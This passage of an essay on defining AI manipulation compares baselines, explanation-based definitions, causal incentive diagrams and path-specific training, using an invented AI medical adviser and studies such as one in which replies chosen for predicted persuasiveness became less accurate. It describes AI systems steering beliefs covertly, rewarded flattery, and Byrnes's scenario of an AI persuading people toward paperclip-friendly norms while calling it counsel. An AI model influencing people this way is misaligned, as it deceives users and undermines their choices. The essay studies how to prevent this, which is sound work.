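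An AI that respected only a person's earlier state could also keep that person from changing for the better. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) describes a hypothetical user, Charlie, whose therapy chatbot learns his preferences at the start and then tries to satisfy them. If Charlie initially approved of his unhealthy thought patterns, the chatbot would probably encourage them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

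Comparing Mara with how she would have been if the adviser had said nothing excludes changes that would have happened anyway. People often mean this comparison when they say that someone made them do something. The European Union's ban on manipulative AI similarly refers to a decision the person would not otherwise have taken.

In 2024 the AI safety researcher Max Harms proposed a baseline of this kind for AI systems. As Steven Byrnes explains in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Harms didn't know how to define the difference between counsel and manipulation, so as a stopgap he suggested penalising an AI for both, by comparing a person's values with what they would be if the AI did nothing. Harms admitted that this would discourage an AI even from talking about the history of philosophy. Byrnes thought the problem was worse, because plain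 facts can also change what a person wants.

Harms replied that he had meant people's basic values, not their plans. In his view, an AI may tell him that the shop is closed, even though this will change his plan to go there, but it shouldn't change how much he cares about pigs by telling him intense stories about their suffering. Byrnes accepted that he might have overstated his objection, but still had no idea how to give the kind of AI he studies a motive based on such an abstract distinction. Some people would also dispute that the stories are manipulation, on the grounds that hearing how pigs suffer is how you find out how much to care about them.

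Harms's reply deals with the closed shop, but his comparison can't detect what happens to Mara. She wants to live long and well whether she hears A or B. The wordings change only her belief about which treatment is more likely to achieve that, so the AI could use any of them without penalty.

The silent baseline also causes trouble when other people try to influence the listener. Suppose a quack will visit Mara tomorrow and talk her out of both treatments. An AI required to leave her as she would have been without it would have to let him succeed. Harms has suggested comparing her with how she would be if the AI froze for only about a minute. This excludes the quack's visit, but over such a short time the silent baseline is almost the same as her earlier belief. This baseline also resets with every conversation, so an adviser could raise Mara's credence by 0.01 in each of 30 conversations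 without any single conversation looking like much of an influence.

### Drift without the system

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, looked for a baseline that allows people's preferences to change. They studied recommender systems, which choose what users of a website or app see next. Their ideal baseline was the preferences a user would develop if she knew about everything on offer and could take it all in. Nobody can observe such a user, so they used the preferences she would develop if the system showed her items at random, and they call this change "natural" drift.

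Carroll and his co-authors tested the idea on simulated users. A system trained for long-term engagement scored 7.49 when judged by the preferences users ended up with, −0.08 by their initial preferences and −1.09 by the preferences that random items would have produced. It had shifted users' preferences towards what it showed them. When the researchers trained the system to score well by all three standards, it scored 5.28, 6.21 and 4.57 respectively, losing about 30 per cent of the engagement but doing far better by the other two standards. The simulated users behaved exactly as programmed, so the result doesn't show how well the method would work on real people.

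A random selection isn't a neutral baseline either. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) simulates users who become more interested in whatever they see, and even a system that chose items at random made their preferences drift. Mara would have a similar problem if her adviser picked true sentences about surgery at random. Most of them might be about rare complications, because there are so many of those.

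Farquhar and colleagues call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify what we want it to be like and easy for someone to do harm by changing it deliberately. A person's political beliefs are an example. To train a system that has no incentive to change those beliefs, its designers need only an estimate of how the beliefs would develop naturally, and don't have to decide which beliefs are right. They can get the estimate by simulating a system they trust, by using a rule about how such beliefs usually change, or by assuming that the beliefs stay as they are.

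This makes people safe only if their beliefs are also "stable", meaning that influence without a motive is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare a stable system to a puzzle box, which opens if you press the right spots but not if you fumble with it. Mara's credence isn't stable, because an adviser who quotes deaths out of habit changes her treatment without trying to.

### Omission and pre-emption

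Philosophers who study harm also need a baseline. On the most widely accepted account, an action harms someone if she would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn this into a formula. Let U be how well off the person is. The expected harm of an action is

E[max(0, U under the default action − U under the actual action)].

The "max" means that one person's gain can't cancel another's loss. In their example, half the patients with a disease die if nobody treats them. One treatment cures 60 per cent of patients and has no effect on the rest, while another cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. With either treatment, 80 per cent of patients recover. The first harms nobody, but the second kills some patients who would have recovered without it, and they make up 10 per cent of all patients. Similarly, two leaflets might improve patients'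 beliefs by the same amount on average, even if one misleads nobody and the other misleads one patient in ten.

The formula doesn't determine the default action. Suppose Alice doesn't give Bob a set of golf clubs. He would have been happier with them, but most people would say that she has only failed to benefit him. But if she works in a golf shop and he has already paid for the clubs, she has harmed him. Richens and colleagues explain the difference by what Alice was obliged to do. The default is that she hands over the clubs in the shop, but not elsewhere.

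The same reasoning applies to silence. A stranger on a train who says nothing to Mara about her illness has no effect on her, because nobody expects him to say anything. Her adviser owes her a briefing, so the adviser's silence, compared with that briefing, lowers her credence by 0.30 and leads her to take the drug instead of the operation. If we use the briefing as the baseline in Tarsney's definition, A and B are both deceptive and B is also manipulative, which seems right for an adviser. But measuring an effect then requires a view about what speakers owe their listeners, and people disagree about that much more in advertising and politics than in medicine.

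Pre-emption is another difficulty. Suppose Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. Bob would have lost them anyway, so Alice seems to have done him no harm. Similarly, if a salesman for the surgical clinic would have said A to Mara a minute later, the adviser's A makes no difference to her. Richens and colleagues solve this by holding Eve's behaviour fixed. Eve didn't rob Bob, so they compare the theft with a situation in which nobody robs him. We could likewise compare Mara with how she would be if neither the adviser nor the salesman had said A.

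However, Richens and colleagues don't think other people's behaviour should always be held fixed. They describe two cases with the same causal structure. In one, Alice steals a dollar from Bob, which prevents Eve from stealing two. In the other, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who can't stop her otherwise, shoots Bob so that he dies painlessly. Intuitively, Alice harms Bob by stealing from him but not by shooting him. To get both answers, they hold Eve's behaviour fixed in the theft but not in the shooting, because Alice shot Bob to prevent the torture.

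This is a problem for anyone who hoped to measure effects without considering motives. Suppose the adviser says A to stop the salesman from telling Mara something even more misleading. To decide whether the baseline should include what the salesman would have said, we would need to know why the adviser spoke. Carroll et al. (2024) reach a related conclusion using the example of a man who doesn't want an AI to show him conspiracy theories, but who would want to see them if it did. They show that the same influence can look desirable if the story changes but the mathematics doesn't. The mathematical model alone therefore may not be enough to decide whether the man's preferences before or after the influence should count.

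Another approach is to specify a default outcome instead of a default action. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) counts someone as harmed only if she ends up below a certain level. For Mara, the level might be a credence within 0.10 of what the evidence supports. Richens and colleagues object that this account misses harms that someone else repairs. If Alice steals Bob's money and Eve repays it out of pity, Bob is no worse off than usual, but Alice still harmed him. Similarly, a nurse might correct the impression that A gave Mara, but the adviser would still have misled her.

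### The usual wording

Using the average of the available wordings as the baseline has the advantage of treating them all alike. We measure how far Mara's belief is from what we would expect if the adviser had picked a wording at random. But the measured effect depends on which options we include. If we include silence, the average falls from 0.625 to 0.56, and the full briefing counts as pushing Mara towards the operation by 0.04 instead of away from it by 0.025. If we count ten paraphrases of A as separate wordings, the average rises to about 0.75, and the effect of A shrinks from 0.175 to about 0.05.

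A comment on Byrnes's essay describes a more elaborate idea and attributes it to the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation, though the commenter has low confidence about the details. Each action an AI could take would lead to a different future version of the person it affects, and the AI should take an action only if these versions would on the whole approve. This prevents the AI from justifying an action just by making the person approve of it. Suppose an advertisement is so persuasive that anyone who sees it wants the world to be full of paperclips. Most of the future versions wouldn't have seen it, and they would object once they learned what it led to. But if one experience would make someone care more about cats, and no experience would make her care more about dogs, the result still depends on how much weight we give to the actions that lead to that experience.

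A different baseline is what a speaker who knows nothing about this particular listener would say. Comparing against it shows what difference the speaker's forecast made. Richens and colleagues suggest a similar baseline for negligent medical decisions, which they would compare with standard clinical practice. For Mara, the standard might be a leaflet that the hospital gives everyone. If the leaflet uses C, an adviser who switches to A because of a forecast about Mara raises her credence by 0.15.

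A baseline set by a standard doesn't help if the standard is bad. Richens and colleagues imagine a doctor who follows the guidelines and gives a treatment that kills the patient through an allergic reaction. Compared with the guidelines, the doctor did no harm. Similarly, if the hospital's leaflet used A, an adviser who said A would count as having no effect on Mara, while one who gave her the full briefing would count as lowering her credence by 0.20. This baseline also counts helpful changes as effects, such as adding an explanation that clears up a mistake only Mara has made.

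### What the evidence supports and what she would conclude

Despite Tarsney's worry about paternalism, we could instead compare Mara's credence with what the evidence supports, regardless of what speakers usually say. But the speaker may be able to choose the evidence, as Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor did when he designed his test. The judge's credence after each result is exactly what the evidence warrants, so by this standard the prosecutor hasn't influenced her at all, although he gets twice as many convictions as a full investigation would.

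Semi-ideal conditions don't require an official view of the evidence, but someone still has to present the information to the listener in some order. Suppose a briefing that starts with survival leaves Mara at 0.66, and one that starts with deaths leaves her at 0.54. The baseline is then the range from 0.54 to 0.66, which includes C but not A or B. That range is precise enough here, but if it ran from 0.40 to 0.75, we couldn't even tell from it whether she would choose the operation.

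Byrnes considers going further and taking as the baseline what a person would conclude on her own, given unlimited time and good conditions. Counsel would move her towards those conclusions, and manipulation would move her away from them. This baseline would correct for the haste and poor reasoning that semi-ideal conditions allow. But Byrnes doubts that such reflection has a well-defined result. A person might go mad if she had forever to think, and many people might never arrive at true beliefs. One of his readers adds that people's desires may contradict each other in ways that no amount of thinking would resolve.

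These doubts matter less for the facts Mara asks about, such as how many patients survive, than for how she should weigh extra years of life against a painful recovery. Tarsney's objection applies to both. We can't know what anyone would believe in fully ideal conditions, so a speaker who claimed to be guiding people towards those beliefs could easily be promoting their own. Even a sincere speaker couldn't prove that they had correctly forecast the result of endless reflection.

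### Baselines that the speaker can change

A speaker who foresees the effects of their words can also change the baseline before anyone measures the effect. Suppose Mara's credence was 0.55 last week, and her adviser then frightened her with a remark that lowered it to 0.30. If the adviser now says A, her distance from the semi-ideal credence of 0.60 falls from 0.30 to 0.20. A has helped relative to her credence just before the adviser said it, but the adviser has made her belief worse relative to last week, when she was only 0.05 away. Investigators can prevent this by measuring the baseline before the speaker and the listener first meet.

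A speaker who talks to enough people can easily change the usual wording. If one AI model advised most of the country's patients and always quoted survival figures, its wording would become the usual one. Leaflets written before the model came into use, or by people who don't use it, would be a better baseline.

Semi-ideal conditions are harder to manipulate, but it is still possible. They include all relevant public information, so a company that sold the operation could publish hundreds of favourable articles and all of them would count. Its AI adviser could influence which facts people regard as relevant, perhaps by persuading them that the length of the recovery hardly matters. An independent group could choose the briefing material and leave out repetition, but its members would then have some of the power Tarsney wanted to withhold from developers and regulators.

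We can also compare a wording with whichever option would have been best for that listener. Richens and colleagues reject this as a general measure of harm, since a medicine isn't harmful just because another would have worked better for some patients. But they allow that it may be the right measure for a doctor who can foresee how each patient will respond, and Mara's adviser is in the same position. The adviser can't make A look better by listing bad alternatives, because they don't change the best option. However, if the briefing is best for Mara, even C falls short of it by 0.05, and it would be harsh to call that manipulation.

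### Measuring the baselines with real people

Researchers can measure the listener's earlier belief by asking her, and they can estimate the silent baseline by leaving some people alone. The experiments on conspiracy theories did something close to both. In one of them, the effect was 14.6 points when measured against people's earlier beliefs and 13.2 points when measured against people who had a conversation about something unrelated.

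The average wording and the standard leaflet are also easy to test, because researchers can list the wordings in advance and assign patients to them at random. Natural drift is harder to test, since it may take months and researchers can't observe preferences directly. This is one reason Carroll and his co-authors used simulated users in 2022.

Tarsney's proposal for approximating semi-ideal conditions would take too much work to repeat for every model. It seems more practical for a few important and common choices, such as whether to have a particular operation, because evaluators could use the same results to test many models. They could also randomize the order of the information to find out how wide the range is. They would have to ask experts, rather than listeners, what the evidence supports, and no experiment can give anyone unlimited time to reflect.

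Even the best of these experiments measures only group totals. Suppose that 60 of 100 patients choose surgery after one wording, and 60 of another 100 do so after a different wording. The wording may make no difference to anyone's choice, or 40 patients in every 100 may choose surgery only after the first wording and another 40 only after the second. The totals would be the same in both cases. But the two cases are very different under the formula for harm, which depends on how the same person would have fared under each option. To find out whether the wording affects Mara's choice, an investigator would have to rely on her adviser's forecasts.

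## Definitions by what explains the choice of words

A baseline shows how much the adviser's words influenced Mara, but not why she heard them. A misprinted leaflet and a calculated half-truth could give her the same false belief, but only the half-truth would have reached her because of its expected effect on her. Explanation-based definitions separate the two cases by whether that effect explains why she received the words, and they don't require anyone to have intended it.

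### Words that occur because they work

In *Can Machines Manipulate Us?*, Pepp, Sterken and colleagues (2024) imagine an engineer at Instagram who builds an algorithm to suggest videos and advertisements that will interest users, as measured by how long they watch and how often they click. After training, the algorithm shows Americans of every political leaning far-right videos that call for insurrection, paired with advertisements for guns. Some viewers sympathise and others are repelled, but both groups keep watching. The engineer did not foresee this. It is still tempting to say that the algorithm manipulated the viewers, especially those who hated what they saw.

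A definition that ignored intentions would count too many things as manipulation. Daniel, who has been sober for three months, recently left a relationship built on heavy drinking. At dinner he sees a stranger who looks like his former partner, and he suddenly wants to get drunk. The stranger has affected his desires without engaging his reason, but hasn't manipulated him, just as the streak of mud didn't manipulate the man who stepped into the road.

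Pepp and colleagues therefore set two conditions. The behaviour must tend to influence people in ways that bypass their rational decision-making, and it must occur partly because of this tendency. The algorithm shows the videos partly because they keep people watching longer than they would rationally choose to. But Daniel's reaction to the stranger's looks is not part of the reason for them.

Suppose two hospitals print identical leaflets that quote only survival figures. At the first, each writer copied the previous writer's leaflet. At the second, a manager tried several leaflets and kept the one that led to the most operations, without asking why it worked. If the word "alive" reassures patients without giving them a reason, the second hospital's leaflet is manipulative on this definition and the first hospital's isn't, even though patients couldn't tell the two apart.

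The same reasoning applies to an adviser who quotes survival figures out of habit. If the adviser learned the habit from a textbook, quoting them is innocent. If the adviser once varied the wording but gradually settled on survival figures because patients who heard about deaths kept refusing surgery, the wording's effect on patients helps explain the habit, even if the adviser never noticed the pattern.

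Frances Kamm argues that a person can act because of an effect without intending it. The definition also covers speakers who do this, if the effect works by bypassing the listener's judgement.

### Indifference to reasons

Klenk's (2024) definition in *Rethinking Manipulation* also doesn't require intentions. He defines manipulation as influence that is aimed at a goal and whose choice of means isn't explained by the purpose of revealing reasons to the target. The goal can be the function of a design. A website that makes subscriptions hard to cancel serves to keep customers, and YouTube's "watch next" algorithm serves to keep people watching. The algorithm doesn't check whether an extremist video gives anyone a reason to watch it.

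Klenk used to call this feature carelessness. He changed the name because it made people think of someone lazy, when many manipulators choose their methods with great care.

His definition conflicts with Pepp and colleagues' when someone exploits a reasonable reaction. In one of Klenk's examples, a politician makes sexist remarks to provoke his opponents. They protest angrily, as he planned, and their protests put off undecided voters. Anger is a reasonable response to sexism, so he hasn't bypassed his opponents' reason. But he didn't choose the remarks to reveal reasons to them, so Klenk counts him as manipulating them.

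To apply the definition, Klenk suggests comparing the method someone chose with the one they would have chosen if they had aimed to reveal reasons. The partisan adviser fails this test because the full briefing would have told Mara more than saying A did. The adviser who gives her the full briefing only for the money passes, although the definition counts this adviser as a manipulator. The test seems to give the better answer, since a disinterested adviser would have given the same briefing.

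Klenk acknowledges the risk of classifying too much of what generative AI does as manipulative. Suppose developers train a model to write replies that people rate highly. The ratings then help explain everything it writes, including a correct explanation of long division. Whether the model is indifferent to reasons seems to depend on why people gave those ratings. Revealing reasons is part of what shaped the model if people rewarded clear explanations, but not if they rewarded flattery.

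Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, recommends his criterion to developers and points out that the definition they adopt affects what they build. He imagines a health assistant that tells a user to be ashamed of a meal they ordered. Developers who define manipulation as hidden influence might add a label saying that an AI wrote the message, while those who define it as indifference to reasons would have to find out why the assistant chose to shame the user.

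### Acting as if there were an incentive

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll and colleagues review earlier definitions under incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases its reward in training. It has intent if we can understand it as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective. Its influence is covert to the extent that people don't know the specific ways it is trying to change them.

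In the first version of their paper, from March 2023, Carroll and colleagues proposed that a system manipulates someone if it acts as if it were pursuing an incentive to change them intentionally and covertly. They left harm out, partly because people disagree about which changes are harmful. They included "as if" to cover systems that have no actual incentive. For example, an untrained recommender with random settings has no objective, but they counted it as manipulating users if it happened to influence them covertly, in many different situations, in ways that kept them watching. Pepp and colleagues would presumably disagree unless somebody had picked the recommender from a large batch because it kept people watching, since its behaviour would otherwise be due to chance.

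The phrase "as if" is too permissive, because any behaviour fits some objective. For a behaviour x, define an objective f with f(x) = 1 and f(y) = 0 for every other behaviour y. Any system that does x is then acting as if it were pursuing f. An objective as complicated as the behaviour itself does not explain that behaviour. Carroll and colleagues suggested considering only objectives that describe the behaviour compactly.

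This requirement makes single statements hard to judge. If an adviser says A to Mara, "say A" describes the behaviour as well as "get her into surgery" does. But if an adviser gives each of 1,000 patients a different description and nearly all of them choose surgery, "get patients into surgery" is far shorter than a list of the descriptions. So the more a speaker tailors their words to each listener, the easier it is to infer an objective from many conversations.

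Carroll and colleagues dropped the proposed definition from the abstract of the version they published later in 2023. They kept the four headings but described the difficulties of including each in a definition.

The three accounts give different answers even in simple cases:

| Case | Pepp and colleagues | Klenk | Carroll and colleagues, first version |
|---|---|---|---|
| The partisan adviser says A | Yes, if A bypasses Mara's reason | Yes | Yes, if she can't see how A is affecting her |
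| An adviser gives the full briefing only for the money | No | Yes | Probably not |
| Leaflets quote survival because each writer copied the last | No | No | Probably not, since "quote survival" is an equally short description |
| An untrained recommender happens to keep people watching | No | No | Yes, if it does so covertly in many settings |

### Taking away the incentive

Developers can turn the idea into a design rule by making sure that a system has nothing to gain from changing a person's beliefs. *Causal influence diagrams* help them check this. Such a diagram shows the system's decision, its reward and the relevant things in between, with arrows running from causes to effects. If a hospital rewards an AI adviser for operations, Mara's diagram contains this path:

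wording → Mara's beliefs → her choice → reward

If the hospital rewards only correct figures, the diagram has two separate paths:

wording → correctness of the figure → reward

wording → Mara's beliefs → her choice

*Agent Incentives* (2021) defines an "instrumental control incentive" as, roughly, an incentive to influence something in order to get reward. A system can have one over Mara's beliefs only if a path runs from its decision, through her beliefs, to its reward. The first diagram has such a path. In the second, the wording still changes her beliefs, but the system gains nothing by changing them.

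A path makes an incentive to control Mara's beliefs possible but doesn't guarantee it. To check for one, we compare the reward a system expects from an action with the reward it would expect if the same action left Mara with the beliefs she would have had under a different action. The partisan adviser scores 9 points by saying A. If the adviser said A but Mara's beliefs stayed as silence would have left them, she would take the drug and the score would be −1. The hurried adviser values only her hearing a correct figure and would score 9 either way, so only the partisan adviser has the incentive.

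The arrows in the diagram must represent real causes. *Agent Incentives* contains examples of diagrams that give all the same probabilities but imply different incentives. A developer could therefore have a diagram that predicted patients' choices perfectly and still be wrong about what the AI adviser gains by influencing them.

Sometimes developers can't remove the path from an action through people's beliefs to reward, because the reward they care about depends on those beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues propose ignoring that path during training. Their "path-specific objective" counts an action's effects on reward except those that pass through a delicate part of the world, such as a person's beliefs. For that part, the training calculation uses an estimate of what would have happened under some default action.

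They illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a man standing beside a river blocks the short way. An ordinary agent pushes him in and takes the short way. An agent with a path-specific objective calculates its reward as if he will stay there whatever it does, so it goes the long way. If he falls in by accident, this agent takes the short way, because it can respond to where he is even though it has no incentive to move him.

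The same method can change what an AI adviser says to Mara. In the version where her neighbour has just died, option A leads her to choose the operation, and every other option leads her to take the drug. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the adviser earns 10 points for an operation and 1 point for each important fact it covers, out of ten, and loses points for time as before.

| Option | Facts covered | Mara's choice | Ordinary score | Score if her beliefs stay where silence would leave them |
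|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | Operation | 10 | 0 |
| B | 1 | Drug | −1 | −1 |
| C | 1 | Drug | −2 | −2 |
| D | 10 | Drug | 4 | 4 |
| Silence | 0 | Drug | 0 | 0 |

With ordinary training, the adviser learns to say A. With the path-specific objective, it learns to give the full briefing, even though the hospital loses an operation as a result. The briefing still changes Mara's beliefs, but that change no longer helps explain why the adviser gives it. If the adviser earned points only for operations, it would do best by saying nothing.

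Farquhar and colleagues tried the method on a simulated recommender system. They treated users' preferences as delicate but let the system build up users' loyalty by serving them well. The method slowed the change in preferences without noticeably affecting accuracy or loyalty. Preferences still changed because even random items shift these users' tastes, and an accurate system shows them the same topics more often.

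Similarly, if an AI adviser is rewarded for brevity, and the shortest accurate descriptions of surgery happen to be the most reassuring, its patients will tend to be overconfident about surgery. On Pepp and colleagues' definition this isn't manipulation, because brevity explains the wording, but the hospital should still correct it. In conversations with several steps, experiments alone can't measure the path-specific effects. Developers have to estimate them, for example in a simulation, which requires a reasonably good model of the listener.

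### Choosing replies by their predicted effect

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, built systems that chose words for their effect on people's opinions. Their three experiments involved 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a model. The researchers compared people whose model argued for the position with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

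In the second experiment, the researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how far each reply would change a person's mind. They paired this "reward model" with two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and the much larger Llama 3.1 405B. At each turn, the chat model produced at least 12 possible replies, and the participant saw the one the reward model ranked most persuasive. The researchers also trained the chat models to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. In a separate test, they told the larger model to use made-up information.

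| What the researchers did | Change in persuasion (points) | Change in the share of claims that were accurate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Selected replies by predicted effect | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Trained on persuasive conversations | +0.26 | +4.89 |
| Told the larger model to make up information | −0.73 | −2.51 |

Only the first change in persuasion was statistically significant. Without selection or imitation, the two models moved people by 7.3 points, so selecting replies made them about a third more persuasive. Selection worked less well on commercial models such as GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, adding an average of 0.63 points to an effect of 9.8 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models may produce more uniform replies, which would give the reward model less to choose between.

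Selection made the two Llama models less accurate, but the false claims may not be why they became more persuasive. The selected replies contained about one more factual claim per conversation. Across the whole study, conversations with more claims tended to be more persuasive, and after adjusting for the total number of claims, the researchers found no evidence that false ones increased persuasion further. Telling a model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive either. This suggests that the false claims were mostly a by-product of including more information.

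The by-product can still be large. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that an AI combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training would move people by 15.9 points. They also estimate that 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with an average of 16 per cent in the study.

These systems were much weaker than Mara's adviser. Giving them information about the listener added only 0.43 points on average, which suggests that they relied mainly on what persuades people in general. The study used models available by May 2025, so it doesn't show how well newer ones can select replies.

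The selected replies clearly meet Pepp and colleagues' second condition, since participants saw each one because of its predicted effect on their opinions. It is less clear that they meet the first, because replies that persuaded people by giving them relevant facts didn't bypass reason. On Klenk's definition, the replies are manipulative even when every claim is true, because the reward model didn't rank them by whether they revealed reasons. On the first definition from Carroll and colleagues, the answer depends on what counts as covert, since participants could read the reply they received but not the 11 or more ranked below it.

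Klenk's answer seems too harsh for a reply that consists of sound and balanced evidence. But the fall in accuracy supports his concern about how the system chose replies. It ranked them by predicted persuasiveness, whether or not they were true, and the replies it chose contained more false claims. A path-specific objective would have made this ranking pointless, because the reward model scored replies only by their effect on opinions.

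### Caring whether the listener understands

In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Steven Byrnes rejects the idea that an AI should give people relevant information and not care what they end up wanting, although he says the idea fits ordinary intuitions about manipulation quite well. He thinks the most important use of advanced AI will be to discover important truths and explain them to people. He doubts that an AI of the brain-like kind he studies could explain anything new and counterintuitive without caring whether people understood. He wants it to be more like a "disagreeable nerd" who notices where people are confused and looks for a clearer explanation. An AI that does this will choose words for their effect on people's beliefs, and those beliefs will affect what people want.

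The AI adviser earns a point for each fact whether or not Mara can follow the briefing, so it has no reason to replace "metastatic" with a phrase she knows. Path-specific training makes it ignore whether she is confused, as well as which treatment she chooses.

One of Byrnes's readers replied that an AI could try to improve people's beliefs about the questions they ask while ignoring what those beliefs lead to. If developers asked it to help write the rules for a future model, it would try to improve their understanding of the relevant considerations, whichever rules they then chose. If it thought a rule would work badly, it could leave a note explaining why, but it shouldn't frame the discussion to get a different rule. The reader accepted that this would sometimes make the AI less helpful.

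For Mara, this means rewarding the adviser for her understanding but not for her choice:

wording → her understanding → reward

her understanding → her choice

The adviser now has an incentive to improve her understanding, but none to influence her choice. That answers Byrnes's objection in part, because an adviser can work hard at explaining without working towards surgery. The two can still be hard to separate in practice. Suppose an independent doctor asks Mara ten questions after the briefing, and the adviser earns a point for each correct answer. The evidence is now almost evenly balanced, and the adviser can foresee the result of each briefing:

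| Briefing | Correct answers | Mara's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Full, survival first | 9 | Operation |
| Full, deaths first | 9 | Drug |
| Short, survival only | 4 | Operation |

The adviser has no reason to give the short briefing, but the two full briefings serve Mara's understanding equally well. If the adviser tosses a coin to choose between them, the coin determines Mara's treatment, and the adviser knows which treatment it will be before speaking. Her treatment still doesn't help explain why the adviser chose those words. A partisan adviser could give the first briefing every time and score just as well on understanding.

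Better prediction makes it easier for a partisan adviser to steer a patient's choice. Someone who can foresee the results of 1,000 briefings may find 50 that lead to nine correct answers, and for each treatment, some of those 50 will probably lead the patient to choose it. Mara could then understand her options as well as any patient and still have the operation because the adviser wanted her to. The hospital could prevent this by setting a rule in advance for choosing between tied briefings, or by having a system choose the briefing using forecasts of her answers, with no access to forecasts of her choice.

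Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuasion was associated with how much participants felt they had learned, so an adviser rewarded for how well informed Mara feels might choose persuasive replies even if its developers didn't care what anyone concluded. The doctor's questions avoid this problem, provided they don't include "Which treatment is better for you?" To mark her answer to that, the doctor would have to decide how much pain an extra year of life is worth to Mara. The doctor could instead ask her what she would gain and lose with each treatment.

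## Whether the concept survives a complete model of the listener

So far we have assumed that Mara makes a choice and that other people can interfere with it. But her adviser predicts her so well that her decision may look like just another event that follows from earlier ones. Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, argues in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (May 2026) that a mind with such a good model of people may have no use for the idea of manipulation. He worries about an AI that starts out averse to manipulating people and then comes to understand them extremely well.

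### The uncaused chooser

People often treat their feelings as properties of things, as when they call nappies disgusting. Byrnes thinks we do the same with surprise. A person, a dog or even a cartoon character seems to have something unpredictable in it that no further information would remove. When we can't predict exactly what someone will do but can predict the result, we say they want that result. If we watch a woman drink coffee, for example, we can't predict exactly how her hand will move, but we know the cup will reach her mouth.

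We think of ourselves in the same way, as having a self whose wants start chains of events but have no causes of their own. This is why a causal explanation of a want can feel like a threat. An empty stomach releases the hormone ghrelin, which makes people want food, and Byrnes says he might see himself as partly its puppet. (He adds that this picture is somewhat specific to mainstream Western culture, but doubts that the alternatives would help.)

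According to Byrnes, we use this picture to decide who manipulated whom. If Bob deceives you about what a button does and you press it, we trace the press back through you to Bob's free will and stop there. We assign blame in the same way to someone who tricks another person into robbing a bank.

But Bob's wishes have causes too, and if we trace them back through his upbringing and biology, we never reach an uncaused choice. Byrnes expects a capable AI to end up with concepts that match the world, and to want or avoid things described in those concepts. The better it models a person, the less sense it can make of the idea that a decision is really that person's own. Someone balancing a pile of rocks doesn't wonder whether he is letting the rocks express themselves. Byrnes suspects that a sufficiently capable AI would come to see people similarly, which would leave its aversion to manipulation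 with nothing to apply to.

The last step needs more support, because an idea can remain useful after we discard a mistaken theory about it. People talked about sunrise before they knew that the earth turns, and astronomers can still predict when it will happen. Byrnes acknowledges that many of our intuitive ideas about physics correspond, imperfectly, to rigorous ones, and he spends much of his essay looking for a rigorous counterpart to manipulation. He concludes that there isn't a useful one, but calls this his current guess.

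He also considers whether the mistake might be harmless. The moon seems to follow him when he walks at night because his visual intuition misjudges its distance, but he could still plan flights to it at NASA, where he would rely on physics rather than intuition. An AI deciding what to say to Mara would likewise rely on its accurate model of her and ignore the intuitive one. Unfortunately, Byrnes thinks the idea of manipulation belongs in the intuitive model.

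### Counsel and manipulation as words of praise and blame

Byrnes also thinks that people often use "counsel" for influence they like and "manipulation" for influence they don't. They treat their own motives similarly, seeing the welcome ones as their own and the unwelcome ones as urges that overpower them. People who become good at changing what others want usually use that skill and call it inspiration or leadership. Byrnes points out that Dale Carnegie's book is called *How to Win Friends and Influence People*, and that nobody would call it *How to Manipulate People into Liking You*.

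He expects that an AI could do the same. Suppose it wants to follow social norms, avoid manipulating people and make as many paperclips as possible. It might gradually persuade people to adopt norms that favour paperclips, while regarding this as helpful advice.

This is a good reason not to let speakers classify their own influence, but it doesn't show that the two words differ only in approval. We can approve of manipulation, and many people would approve of Irving's attempt to stop Tonya from going back to her abusive partner. We can also disapprove of counsel, such as a lawyer's clear and accurate explanation of how a client can avoid paying his workers.

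### Manipulation described by beliefs, preferences and control

One commenter on Byrnes's essay tried to describe manipulation without mentioning free will. In this description, two people, H and A, each have preferences. A says something false or only partly true, which predictably gives H incorrect beliefs, and H then acts on those beliefs in a way that furthers A's preferences. A complete model of H would make every part of it easier to check.

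Byrnes answered that the assumption of free will is "the water we're swimming in", even if a single example doesn't mention it. He thought this example relied mainly on two ideas he had already discussed, that A is optimising for what H will want and that an observer who sympathised with H would dislike the exchange. The commenter replied that being able to give the description at all refuted the claim that the concept depends on a false picture. Byrnes then said he had only meant that a precise definition might not exist. He thinks we shouldn't be as confident that manipulation can be defined as we are that a mathematician could in principle define a sock.

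The commenter seems to be right about deception. The description is less useful when a speaker changes what the listener wants, because it's unclear which preferences to consult. Byrnes illustrates this with a suggestion by the AI researcher Abram Demski that we recognise something as an agent when we can predict its ends better than its means. Suppose an AI brainwashes a man into wanting paperclips above all else, and he then carries out a brilliant plan for making them. By this standard he is still an agent, although most people would say that the AI had taken away his agency.

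Another commenter turned to control theory, the mathematics of devices such as thermostats. A thermostat controls the temperature because it acts to reduce the gap between the actual temperature and the setting. If someone opens a window, the heating runs more, and every step in that process has a cause. Byrnes agreed that such a concept is well defined, but said that it could exist alongside a muddled everyday idea of wanting. He thought it pointless to argue about whether the everyday idea "really" means the precise one. He gave the example of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who defended a kind of free will in a 1984 book, then wrote in a new preface in 2015 that perhaps he should have recommended dropping the term.

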